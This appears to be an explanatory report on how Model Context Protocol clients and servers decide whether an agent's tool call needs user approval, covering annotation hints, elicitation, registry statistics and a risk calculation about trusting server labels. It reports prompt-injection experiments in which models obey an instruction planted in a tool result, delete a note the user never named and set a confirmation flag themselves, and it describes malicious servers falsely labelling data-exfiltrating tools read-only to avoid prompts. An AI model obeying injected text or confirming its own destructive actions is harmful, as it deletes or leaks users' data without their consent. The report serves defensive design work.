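# Who decides whether an AI agent's tool call is risky: labels supplied by the server and classification by the client

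## Background: agents, clients, servers and approval prompts

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as functions that search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or move money. The model only produces text, so an application has to recognise a tool request in that text and pass it to a program that can carry it out. A third party often writes that program. For every request, the application either goes ahead or stops to ask the user. The right choice depends on how risky the request is, but the application's developers may know nothing about the tool except what its supplier has written.

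The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the common way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, cite a marketplace that listed more than 18,000 programs that supply tools about a year later. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in the protocol's official registry.

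### Client, server and model

The client is the application the user works in, such as a coding assistant or a chat program. It runs the model, keeps the conversation and forwards the model's tool calls. In MCP's documentation, this application is the "host", and a "client" is a connector inside it that communicates with one server. The difference hardly matters for approval, because Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns all handling of consent and user authorization to the host.

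The server is the program that offers tools and carries out the calls. It may run on the user's own machine or on the internet, and one client can connect to many servers at once. By design, a server receives only the information it needs. The full conversation stays with the client, and no server should be able to see into another.

Because of this division, neither side has all the information needed to judge risk. The server's developer knows what the code does, but the server receives only the request and cannot check whether the user wanted it. The client has the conversation and can compare the request with what the user typed, but its information about the tool is usually limited to a description.

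### The life of a tool call

For example, a small server might store a user's notes and offer three tools. `list_notes` returns the titles of all notes, `delete_note` removes the note with a given title, and `get_report` returns a written summary of the notes on a given topic. (Yao and colleagues built a test server around the first two.) The user types "list my notes and delete the one titled 'old draft'".

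Before the model can do anything, the client needs to know which tools exist. It sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry per tool. The entry for `delete_note` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Delete the note with the given title",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "title": { "type": "string" } },
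    "required": ["title"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": true }
}
```

The name identifies the tool, and the description explains it in ordinary language. The input schema formally defines the arguments it accepts, here a single piece of text called `title`. The annotations are optional fields where the server's author can declare whether the tool only reads, destroys data, can be called repeatedly without harm, or reaches outside systems. The list of tools can change later, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines a notification that a server can send to prompt clients to fetch it again.

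The client then gives the model the tool definitions together with the user's request, and the model picks a tool. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the model reads the name, schema and description but cannot inspect the code behind them while it plans. It therefore cannot tell a `get_report` tool that only returns reports from one that also secretly sends a copy of every report to a third party, if their definitions are the same.

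For the notes request, the model first outputs a call to `list_notes`, which takes no arguments. The client forwards the call to the server as a `tools/call` message, the server runs its code and returns the titles, and the client adds them to the model's input. The model then outputs a call to `delete_note` with the title "old draft". The note still exists at this point, because the model has only produced text that names a tool and an argument. The server deletes the note only after the client forwards the call.

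### Where a person can be asked

Between the model's request and the server's action there are two places to put a question to the user.

The client can show an approval prompt before it forwards the call. The prompt names the tool, ideally displays the arguments, and blocks the call until the user answers. MCP's page on tools recommends showing the arguments so that the user can catch malicious or accidental leaks of private data. If the user refuses, the server never receives the call. When Yao and colleagues cancelled the dialog in two command-line coding agents, Crush and Codex CLI, nothing reached their test server. Letting a call run without a prompt is called auto-approval.

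The other place is at the server, through a mechanism that MCP calls elicitation. The server has no screen of its own in front of the user, so it has to go through the client. Under the revision of July 2026, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes, it works as follows:

1. The client forwards the call, say `delete_note` with "old draft".
2. The server holds off and replies that it needs input, enclosing a message and, usually, a short form.
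3. The client shows the message to the user and makes clear which server is asking. The user accepts, declines or closes the dialog without choosing.
4. The client sends the original call again with the user's answer attached, and the server deletes the note or leaves it alone.

Earlier revisions let the server send its question to the client as a separate request. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaced that with the reply-and-retry pattern, a breaking change for existing software. Servers can also use elicitation for purposes unrelated to risk, such as collecting a missing username.

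An elicitation protects less than an approval prompt does. The call has already left the client when the question appears, so the server has the arguments whatever the user answers. A malicious server can omit the question. An honest server can ask only if the client supports elicitation, which the client declares with each request. If the client does not support it, the server must go ahead (fail open) or refuse (fail closed), and Yao and colleagues note that the specification does not settle which. They found a server for managing Kubernetes clusters whose confirmation rules let the call proceed by default in that situation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect clients to stop destructive calls.

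The server cannot easily check that expectation, because it receives the same message whether the user has just approved the call or nobody has looked at it. The client and server may therefore both ask the user to approve the same deletion, or neither may ask because each relies on the other to do so.

The Model Context Protocol page on tools says there "SHOULD" always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny ...". In technical standards, a capitalised "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation that implementers may set aside for good reason. The page leaves the form of the interaction to the application. A draft overview of the Model Context Protocol specification goes further and says that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives such words their binding sense only when they are capitalised. The overview also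 acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its principles of consent, which is unsurprising because the protocol governs messages between programs, while approval takes place between a program and a person.

### Prompt injection

An agent can make a harmful tool call that its user never asked for. One cause is prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow someone other than the user. Language models act on instructions they find in their input. In a post on annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) accept that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page, an email or a calendar event. Tool results enter the model's input on every round, so any tool that returns text written by other people can carry an injection.

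Yao and colleagues measured how often this succeeds when no person has to approve the tool calls. They gave agents the notes request described above, on a server where `list_notes` returned the titles followed by a planted instruction to delete another note that the user had not mentioned. They ran five low-cost models through four software kits for building agents, none of which asks for approval by default. Four of the models deleted that note in 479 of their 960 combined runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did not delete it in any of its 240 runs.

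The simplest version of the server had a destructive annotation and no other safeguard. In runs on this version, the number of attempts among the four susceptible models ranged from 8 in 80 runs (Gemma 4 26B) to 80 in 80 (GPT-4o-mini), and all 180 attempts succeeded. The label was accurate but had no effect, because no component acted on it. The experiment used cheap models, so it doesn't show how often stronger ones would attempt the call. If a stronger model did attempt it, though, the call would still go through unless there was an approval prompt.

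Another version of the server refused to delete anything unless the call included the argument `confirm=true`. The model fills in the arguments, so it can confirm its own deletions. Even when the planted text did not mention the flag, the models set it themselves and completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions. Yao and colleagues therefore count a confirmation only when the decision comes from outside the model.

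### Three sources of harm

Prompt injection through a tool result can happen without a bad server, though other failures require one. A safeguard's design should depend on which failure it is meant to stop, because the server's description of its own tools is not equally reliable in each case.

A malicious server is one whose operator intends harm, or one that an attacker has taken over. Huang and colleagues study such an adversary, who hides instructions in tool descriptions, a technique called tool poisoning. This is a form of prompt injection that reaches the model before any tool call, because the client gives the model the descriptions first. The operator also controls the annotations, so the label may be part of the attack. The protocol does not stop a server from labeling a `get_report` tool read-only when the tool copies the user's notes to a stranger. The MCP maintainers acknowledge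 that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete files with it.

The label can be correct when the server is honest but the model is misled. `delete_note` does what its entry says, but the call is wrong because the model has taken an instruction from the wrong person or misunderstood the user. Yao and colleagues tested this case. An accurate warning is useful if the client responds to it, but the warning is the same for the deletion the user requested and the one the attacker wanted, because both call the same tool and differ only in the note's title.

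The remaining case is an honest server with a mistaken label. Suppose `get_report` at first only read notes, and its author marked it read-only. A later version also saves each report and overwrites the previous one, but nobody updates the label. Shi and colleagues list stale documentation and gradual changes in features among the ordinary causes of such mismatches. They used an automated checker built on a language model to compare 19,200 tool descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them, and it judged 9.93% inconsistent. The checker examined names, schemas and descriptions, but not annotations. The figure includes both honest errors and deliberate deception, because comparing text with code cannot distinguish them. A client cannot distinguish them either, because it receives the same entry from a careless author of `get_report` as from a malicious one.

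### Which calls need a prompt

A client could guard against all three dangers by prompting before every call, if users read every prompt. Anthropic's experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, gives reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the agent asked by default before running commands or modifying files, and that this leads over time to "approval fatigue" (also called consent fatigue), in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the prompts. Anthropic published that figure while arguing for fewer prompts, and it acknowledges that most of the requests were probably safe and routine. A careful user would also approve nearly all such requests, but even then most of the interruptions would have prevented no harm.

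Clients want to skip the prompt for harmless calls and keep it for the rest, so someone has to decide which calls are harmless. This seems easy in the notes example, where the client can auto-approve `list_notes` and ask about `delete_note`. `get_report` is harder because its name suggests that it only reads data, but only its code could confirm that. The server's author is the obvious source and can describe the tool's behavior in its annotations, but these may be false, out of date or missing. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools offered by a random sample of registry servers. Alternatively, the client can judge the call itself, using fixed rules or another model, or rely on a third party that has examined the server.

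## What a server can declare about its tools

The `annotations` object in a tool's entry has four yes-or-no fields: `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint` and `openWorldHint`. A fifth field, `title`, holds a display name. Tool results can also carry annotations, but those record details such as the intended audience of a piece of text, not the tool's risk.

### The four hints

The definitions below follow the Model Context Protocol's schema, which the protocol's Python library reproduces field by field. The client actions are examples from the maintainers' post about annotations on the protocol's blog.

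| Field | If true | If false | If omitted | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify it | false | Skip the approval prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool only adds things | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | Repeating it may have a further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
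| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities | Its domain is closed | true | Check the output for untrusted content and note that the call crosses a trust boundary |

Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, while raising it by one degree is not. The schema gives web search as an example of a tool with an open domain and memory as an example of one with a closed domain.

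`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` matter only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy anything, and repeating the call has no further effect. `openWorldHint` always applies, because a read-only tool may read from a private store or from the whole web. The 16 possible combinations of the four values therefore have only 10 distinct meanings.

A client that follows the pessimistic defaults treats an unannotated tool as one that may modify data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. For such a client, the `destructiveHint: true` in the entry for `delete_note` above adds nothing to the default except some evidence that the author thought about it. An author can change that client's behavior only by declaring the less alarming value. The maintainers' advice to authors is to mark read-only tools as read-only, additive tools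 as non-destructive and closed tools as closed. These are safe labels, meaning annotations that give a client reason to scrutinize a tool less, while warning labels, such as "destructive", give it reason to scrutinize the tool more.

The client has to fill in the defaults itself. In the Python library, an omitted hint arrives as `None`, which Python treats as false in a simple condition. Code written as "if `destructive_hint`, show a warning" would skip the warning for every tool that omits the field, which is the opposite of what the schema prescribes.

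The definitions are also narrower than the everyday meanings of the words. A tool that sends an email only adds a message, so its author can truthfully call it non-destructive even though nobody can unsend the email. "Read-only" means only that a tool modifies nothing, so a web search qualifies even though it sends the search terms off the user's machine. No field indicates whether a tool passes private data to others. `openWorldHint` comes closest, but it covers any outside contact, whether the tool is sending or receiving data.

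### Labels for the notes server

An honest author of the notes server could fill in the fields like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false |
| `get_report`, which only reads | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| `get_report`, after the update that saves each report over the last | false | true | true | false |

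Some of these values depend on details that only the author knows. `delete_note` is idempotent if titles are unique, because a second call for "old draft" finds nothing left to delete. If two notes can share a title, the second call may delete the other one, so the right value is false. The updated `get_report` is idempotent if the same notes always produce the same report. If a language model writes the summary, each call may replace the saved text with different text.

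The `openWorldHint` value for `list_notes` is correct by the schema's definition because the notes sit in the server's own store, but it is a poor guide to whether the output is safe to read. A closed store can hold text that an outsider wrote. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the planted instruction reached the model through the result of a tool that reads from such a store, and a client that inspected only the output of open-world tools would have missed it. The maintainers add that "external" can mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs.

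For some time, server developers had few examples of the hints to copy. The protocol's maintainers publish an example server called Everything, which demonstrates each feature. In January 2026, the contributor olaservo (2026) proposed *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, a change to add all four hints to the server's 18 tools. According to its description, only one of the tools already had any. The change was merged that May, more than a year after the hints entered the protocol.

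### How the hints came about

Basil Hosmer of Anthropic wrote the change that introduced tool annotations, according to the third-party site MCP Blog (2026), and it became part of the protocol's revision of 26 March 2025. During the review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including `title`, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

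The Model Context Protocol post describes the outcome as a compromise. The specification calls every field a hint and requires clients to treat hints as untrusted by default. Each client then decides how much weight to give them, based on the information it has about the server.

The specification states the compromise twice, but only one version is binding. The Model Context Protocol page on tools states that clients "MUST" consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The more specific comments in the schema say that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. But this "should" is in lower case, so the binding rule covers how developers regard a label, not what they may do with it. Neither passage defines a trusted server, so Spahr-Summers's question has an answer only for clients that have some other reason to trust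 the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations in the revision of 28 July 2026, and the fields, defaults and warnings match those in the Model Context Protocol schema of November 2025. However, each `tools/list` result now includes a lifetime during which the client can reuse the list instead of fetching it again; an example in the documentation sets it to five minutes. A client may therefore rely on a label that the server's author has already corrected. The list also must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, although it can change over time and depend on the user's authorization. A server that follows this rule cannot give `delete_note` a stronger warning because of what the agent did a minute earlier.

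The maintainers have deliberately kept the set of fields small. They rejected `taskHint`, a proposed annotation about how a client should run a long job, because it did not describe the tool's behavior, and put the information in a separate `execution` field. They kept `title` because they thought it had no bearing on trust and a bad one would only produce a bad display name. Hosmer's caution seems better founded here. Under the schema's order of precedence, a client displays a tool's title, if it has one, instead of its name, so `delete_note` could appear in an approval prompt as "Tidy notes", and a user who decides by the display name would be relying on the server's own text.

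### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol post distinguishes a hint, which informs a decision, from a contract, which enforces one. `readOnlyHint: true` on `list_notes` is a hint and does not constrain the code. If the code has to use a read-only database login, any attempt to delete a note fails, whatever the label or the code contains. The maintainers propose a test for new annotations based on this difference. If a field is useful only when it is accurate, its proposer is asking for a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the tool's runtime environment.

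`readOnlyHint` does badly on this test because its main suggested use is to skip the approval prompt, which is unsafe if the hint is false. The maintainers consider the hint no basis for action when the server is untrusted. They recommend that clients use annotations to improve the interface and rely on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for safety guarantees. On that reading, a "read-only" label is a reason to skip the prompt only if the client already trusts the server's author or something else limits the damage.

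Even an accurate hint may omit details the client needs. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses "contract" for a reusable declaration that software can build on when a multi-step job fails partway. Suppose an agent calls a tool to pay an invoice, and the connection drops before the client learns whether the payment went through. Trying again may pay the invoice twice, while assuming success may leave it unpaid. `idempotentHint: true` would indicate that repeating the call is harmless, but the annotation has no field for an idempotency key, a unique identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request. A tool that accepts such a key can declare it only as an ordinary argument, so each client has to learn about it separately for each tool.

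Trofimov and Novikov list eight failures of this kind. In one, an agent buys a non-refundable flight, then cancels the trip because it exceeds the budget. For each failure, they work out what a tool would have to expose to rule it out and check whether the four hints can express it. The idempotence hint partly helps against duplicated effects, but the annotations provide nothing that the other seven failures require. For instance, labeling a booking tool "destructive" does not indicate whether the client can reverse the booking.

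### One label per tool or one per call

The hints are part of the tool's definition, so the tool's author chooses them before anyone knows the arguments. This works for `delete_note`, since every successful call deletes something, but it works poorly for more general tools. For example, the Model Context Protocol page on tools describes `execute_sql`, which runs any database query the model writes. One call might count the rows in a table and the next might delete the table. An honest author has to label the tool for the worst case, so a client that follows the label asks the user about every harmless query too. Splitting the tool into one for reading and one for writing would let each have an accurate label, but this isn't practical for a tool like a command line, which is meant to accept any command.

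SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, proposes labels that the server works out for each call. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the main route for Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* to bring major changes into the protocol.) The proposal adds a request called `tools/resolve`, with which a client can ask for metadata that fits particular arguments. For `execute_sql` it would work roughly as follows:

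1. The model outputs a call that contains a query.
2. Before running anything, the client sends the server a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and the query.
3. The server returns refined metadata, for example that this query only reads.
4. The client decides whether to show an approval prompt and, if the call may proceed, sends the usual `tools/call` message.

The design borrows from the Language Server Protocol, which lets code editors get details from language tools on demand, and from the preliminary requests that web browsers send before some cross-site requests.

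If the server is honest and its analysis is right, a label for each individual call can spare the user many prompts without hiding the dangerous queries. But it gives the client no new reason to trust the server. It also adds a round trip and, like elicitation, sends the arguments to the server before the user has approved anything. If the arguments contain private data, that data leaks at step 2.

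### Proposals for more labels

Several other proposals would expand the vocabulary servers can use to describe their tools. The proposals' statuses given here come from the maintainers' March 2026 post and the April charter of the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool annotations, whose leaders are from GitHub and OpenAI.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862 | Metadata for a particular call, through `tools/resolve` | Draft |
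| SEP-1913 | Labels for trust and for the sensitivity of data | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Preferences about which model should use a tool | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal (March) |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal (March) |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal (March) |

None of these proposals appears among the changes in the July revision. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, a "draft" is a proposal that is ready for review but still awaits both the review and a decision by the core maintainers. The interest group's opening agenda does not include the three single-field proposals, though the charter describes that agenda as incomplete.

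SEP-1913 comes closest to filling the gap on disclosure. Engineers at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into shortcomings while using MCP in production. kapil8811 submitted an experimental Python library for it in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. The library lets a server declare what kind of sensitive data is involved (health, personal or financial data, or credentials), where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call may be. An honest server could declare that `get_report` handles personal data and where the report goes. The proposal also includes rules for carrying labels through a session. As with the existing hints, the server fills in all these fields itself.

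SEP-1984 drew a more basic objection from the maintainer Jonathan Hefner, who commented on an early draft that it was unclear "how a client would behave differently when presented with these annotations". The first test for any new field in the Model Context Protocol post is whether a client would act on it. If none would, the field probably doesn't belong in the protocol. Organisations that run both the server and the client can already add private fields to each tool's `_meta` object, under names that include the organisation's own domain. A company could label its internal tools this way and program its own client to respond. Clients from other developers would ignore the labels, so this cannot help a user who connects an unfamiliar server to an ordinary chat program.

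The interest group can only make recommendations. Its Model Context Protocol page still lists as open questions whether annotations should be able to change between calls and whether tool results should carry their own annotations. With labels on results, the notes server could mark one list of notes as containing text from strangers and leave other lists unmarked, which a label on the tool's definition cannot do.

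### Comparable fields in other protocols

WebMCP, a proposed browser interface through which a web page offers tools to an agent, has two relevant hints. Its `readOnlyHint` does the same job as MCP's. Its `untrustedContentHint` marks a tool whose output may include content that the page's author does not vouch for, such as forum comments. MCP has no separate field for this, so the client has to infer it from `openWorldHint`. In WebMCP, the author of a notes page could mark `list_notes` as both read-only and likely to return untrusted text. `untrustedContentHint` helps with honest sites that display other people's writing, but an attacker would leave it out.

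The Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents. An agent can label each tool call with a kind, such as read, edit, delete or execute. The label comes from the program that runs the model, not from the tool's supplier, and mainly helps the editor display what is happening. Agent2Agent, a protocol for delegating work between agents, has no comparable field. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills with names, descriptions, tags and examples, and a reader has to judge the risk from those.

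The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also leaves part of the risk judgement to the server when the server requests information from the user. The MCP page on elicitation forbids servers to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials in a form that the client displays. Servers must send the user to a web page instead, so that the secret does not pass through the client. The page defines "sensitive information" as only secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions. Servers may decide whether to use a form to ask for a name, an email address or a username, provided the user can review and decline the request. The request has no field for sensitivity, so to warn users about personal questions, a client has to recognise them from the wording and the form.

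### What servers declare in practice

Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers use the four hints. Their snapshot of the official registry on 27 July 2026 contained 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no remote address, and examining those would have meant running their code. The researchers sent a `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. For each of the 98,291 tools returned, the researchers recorded whether each hint was true, false or omitted.

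At least one hint was present on 74.0% of the tools, but many of those tools come from a single publisher, listed in the registry as io.github.pipeworx-io. It runs 1,274 of the servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, all with the four hints filled in. Without it, the share of tools with any hint falls to 52.8%. The most common pattern overall is read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It covers 39.9% of tools and is largely this publisher's template. Only 7.3% of everyone else's tools use it, and the most common pattern among those tools is to have no annotations at all. The presence of a hint is therefore weak evidence that somebody considered that particular tool.

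*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* covers a different part of the registry. Afsar drew 400 servers at random from those distributed as JavaScript packages through npm, which run on the user's own machine. He tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials, and 195 started. Of the 194 that offered tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none.

| | Remote servers | Remote servers without the largest publisher | Random local servers |
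|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% | not reported |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% | not reported |

The census excludes servers that are available only as local packages, while the random draw consists entirely of them. Both studies count tools, although the decision to annotate is usually made once for a whole server or, at a large publisher, for all its servers. The table shows the effect on the census. In the random draw, the largest server offers 300 of the 2,766 tools, so its author's choice alone moves the result by about 11 percentage points. The 2,766 tools reflect only 194 such choices, which makes the sample less precise than its size suggests. The share of tools without annotations also depends on how the servers are selected. It was 41.5% instead of 58.8% when Afsar used the same method on 24 hand-picked servers,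 because well-known reference servers tend to have annotations.

In the census, 3.1% of tools are declared destructive, but this figure doesn't measure how many can destroy data. `destructiveHint` is present on 65.8% of tools, most of which are also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a value that counts. Another 26.0% have no annotations and are destructive by default. A client that applies the defaults would therefore have to treat at least 29% of tools as potentially destructive, most of them because they have no annotations.

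Neither study checked the labels against the tools' behavior. Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools in their census, and Afsar called none with side effects, so their figures don't show how many of the tools marked read-only actually are.

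## When a server's label can be believed

A client that auto-approves every tool labeled "read-only" lets the server's author decide which calls the user gets to see. The schema's warning against doing this for untrusted servers, which Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema* repeats, rests on an argument in four steps:

1. The server's author writes the label.
2. Nothing in the protocol checks it. The client receives neither the code nor any proof of what the code does.
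3. The operator of a malicious server gains by writing a safe label. It costs one field, and a client that responds by skipping the approval prompt takes the user out of the path of a harmful call.
4. Malicious servers will therefore carry the safe label at least as often as honest ones, so the label cannot separate the two.

The third step holds only if clients skip prompts because of the label. Until they do, an attacker gains nothing from a false label, and most labels might well be true. Even a survey that found every current label accurate would not show that clients could safely start relying on them, because that reliance would give attackers a motive to lie.

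### The chance of malice, in invented numbers

Suppose that 1% of tools come from malicious servers, which label everything read-only, and that half of the tools from honest servers carry the same label. These figures are invented. Among 10,000 tools, all 100 from malicious servers have the label, as do 4,950 of the 9,900 from honest servers. A tool with the label therefore has a 1.98% chance (100 in 5,050) of coming from a malicious server, compared with 1% for tools overall.

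In general, let m be the share of tools that are malicious, a the share of malicious tools with the label, and h the share of honest tools with it. The chance that a labeled tool is malicious is then

m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × h)

The label raises suspicion if a is larger than h, lowers it if a is smaller, and carries no information about malice if they are equal. With m held at the invented 1%:

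| Malicious tools with the label (a) | Honest tools with the label (h) | Chance of malice, given the label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2% |

The values of h are realistic. In the registry census by Trofimov and Novikov, publishers declared at least 52.8% of all tools read-only, or at least 26.0% when the largest publisher is excluded.

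Only the last row is reassuring, and it requires most attackers to give up the label that gets them past the prompt. They might do so for a tool named `delete_note`, where "read-only" would look absurd, but they have no reason to for `get_report`. An attacker who worries about standing out can also copy the labeling habits of honest authors, which makes a equal to h, so the label gives the client no new information.

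### When skipping a prompt pays

Although the label doubles the estimated chance that a tool is malicious, 98% of the labeled tools in the example are not. Asking the user about all of them would mostly waste the user's time, so the client also has to consider how much damage a harmful call would do.

Let p be the chance that a call is harmful, L the loss if a harmful call runs, q the chance that the user would refuse a harmful call, and c the burden of asking, including the demand on the user's attention. Asking reduces the expected loss by p × q × L, so the client should skip the prompt when that amount is below c. Users miss some harmful calls, so the reduction is smaller than the full expected loss, p × L.

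Suppose, again with invented figures, that a prompt costs 10 cents and every call to a malicious tool does harm, so p is 2%. With perfectly attentive users, the client should skip the prompt if the loss would be under $5. With users who catch one harmful call in ten, the limit rises to $50. If the notes contain contracts whose exposure would cost $10,000, prompting prevents $20 of losses per call on average, even with the inattentive users. If malicious tools do harm on only one call in a hundred, that falls to 20 cents, still twice the cost of the prompt.

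A client can therefore have good reason to skip a prompt when little is at stake, but that reason does not come from the safe label. The label raised the chance of malice from 1% to 2%, so as far as malice goes, a client with good reason to skip the prompt after reading the label had a stronger reason before reading it.

### Labels that raise scrutiny and labels that lower it

Warning labels come from the same untrusted author, but believing a false one does far less damage.

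| The client believes | If the label is true | If the label is false |
|---|---|---|
| A safe label | The user avoids a needless prompt | A harmful call can run unseen and cost the user the data |
| A warning label | The user can stop a risky call | The user answers a needless prompt |

In the invented figures, a false warning costs 10 cents and a false safe label can cost $10,000. An attacker also gains a lot from falsely labeling a tool "read-only" but usually gains nothing from drawing attention to a harmless one, so a warning is less likely than a safe label to be deliberately false.

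A client should therefore let an untrusted label raise scrutiny but never lower it. The client first decides how to treat a call without looking at the annotations, then checks them and takes the stricter of the two results. This way, annotations can never get a tool less scrutiny than it would get without them. Suppose the user has told the client to stop asking about `get_report`, and its honest author later relabels it destructive because it now overwrites a saved file. The client then starts asking again. If a malicious author instead labels the tool read-only, the client treats it like any unannotated tool.

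If a client knows nothing about a tool except its annotations, the rule forces it to ask the user about every tool on an untrusted server. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of a milder policy, under which clients believe safe labels but ask about everything else. They looked at tools that their software had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out on inspection not to be. Across 25 applications, the share of application–tool pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Disbelieving the safe labels too could add at most the remaining 17.4 percentage points, so most of the increase comes from tools without a safe label. The flagged tools have suspicious names or descriptions, so the proportions for ordinary tools may differ.

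The rule works less well when a server marks every tool as destructive. If the notes server does this, the client asks the user before calling `list_notes` as well as `delete_note`. The client still asks before every dangerous call, but the many pointless warnings can make the user less attentive to all prompts, including those for other servers' tools.

The client can fix this without breaking the rule, which allows it to raise scrutiny because of a label but does not require it to. If a server gives every tool the same label, that label cannot help the client tell the tools apart, so the client can disregard it and return to its own judgement. An attacker gains nothing by provoking this, because the client then treats the server as it would an unlabeled one. Uniform labels are fairly common. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 23.3% of servers with several tools and at least one hint used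 the same pattern of hints on every tool, though the pattern was not necessarily a warning.

### Harm that an approval prompt cannot stop

If a local server is malicious, it makes little difference whether the client believes its labels, because the server can usually do its damage without a tool call. It is a program on the user's machine, and unless something confines it, it can read or delete files as soon as it starts, before the model has called any tool. A confirmation prompt before `get_report` therefore does little to protect the user, who needs a sandbox or a different server.

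A remote server depends on the client for data. Each call discloses something new, and a prompt that displays the arguments lets the user withhold it. If an attacker runs a remote `get_report` tool and falsely labels it "read-only", a client that auto-approves the call because of that label can let the model send private text from the conversation without anyone seeing it, so the false label does help the attacker. The objection also overlooks developers who mislabel their tools by mistake and aren't planning any harm.

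### Checking the label against other signals

The Model Context Protocol post on annotations suggests feeding untrusted hints to a policy engine, which is software that applies an organisation's rules to each call. It argues that the hints need not be perfectly trustworthy if the engine compares them with other signals. One of its example rules blocks open-world tools once a session has accessed private data.

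This works only if the other signals come from a source other than the server. The server's author writes the tool's name, description, schema and annotations, so an attacker can easily make them agree. Suppose the client has an independent check that catches 90% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In the example of 10,000 tools, 10 malicious and 9,405 honest tools pass the check, so the chance that a tool is malicious falls about ninefold, from 1% to 0.11%. Among the tools that pass and also carry the read-only label, the chance is 0.21%, so the label still doubles the risk.

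Disagreement between signals is more useful. A read-only label on a tool whose schema has an `overwrite` argument points to a mistake or a lie, and either is a reason to ask for confirmation. The example rule about private data also works for tools labeled open-world. It would miss a tool falsely labeled as closed-domain, so the engine has to assume an open domain for untrusted servers, regardless of the hint.

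### Honest servers with inaccurate descriptions

The 1% figure is invented and may be far too high. If nearly all servers are honest, ignoring their labels discards useful information. The calculation so far also covers only malicious servers, but a client faces risks from prompt injection and model mistakes too. An accurate read-only label indicates less risk from both, because a misled model cannot delete anything with a tool that only reads.

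The two risks can be compared using more invented numbers. Suppose one in five unlabeled honest tools can destroy data, and a misled model makes a harmful call to such a tool once in 1,000 calls. An unlabeled tool then does harm in 0.02% of calls. If malicious tools misbehave once in 100 calls, a tool labeled safe also does harm in 0.02% of calls, since 2% of labeled tools are malicious. The labeled tool is then no safer than an unlabeled one. But if only 0.1% of all tools are malicious, the figure for labeled tools falls to about 0.002%, making them about ten times safer than unlabeled ones.

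The rule against lowering scrutiny is therefore a precaution rather than a result of probability alone. It is meant for a client that cannot measure how common malicious servers are and whose own behavior affects how common they become. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and found no tool description with obvious hidden instructions for the model. However, his scanner could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, and it could not detect disguised instructions or false annotations. Publishers in a registry open to anyone may also become less honest once a single field lets a tool skip the approval prompt.

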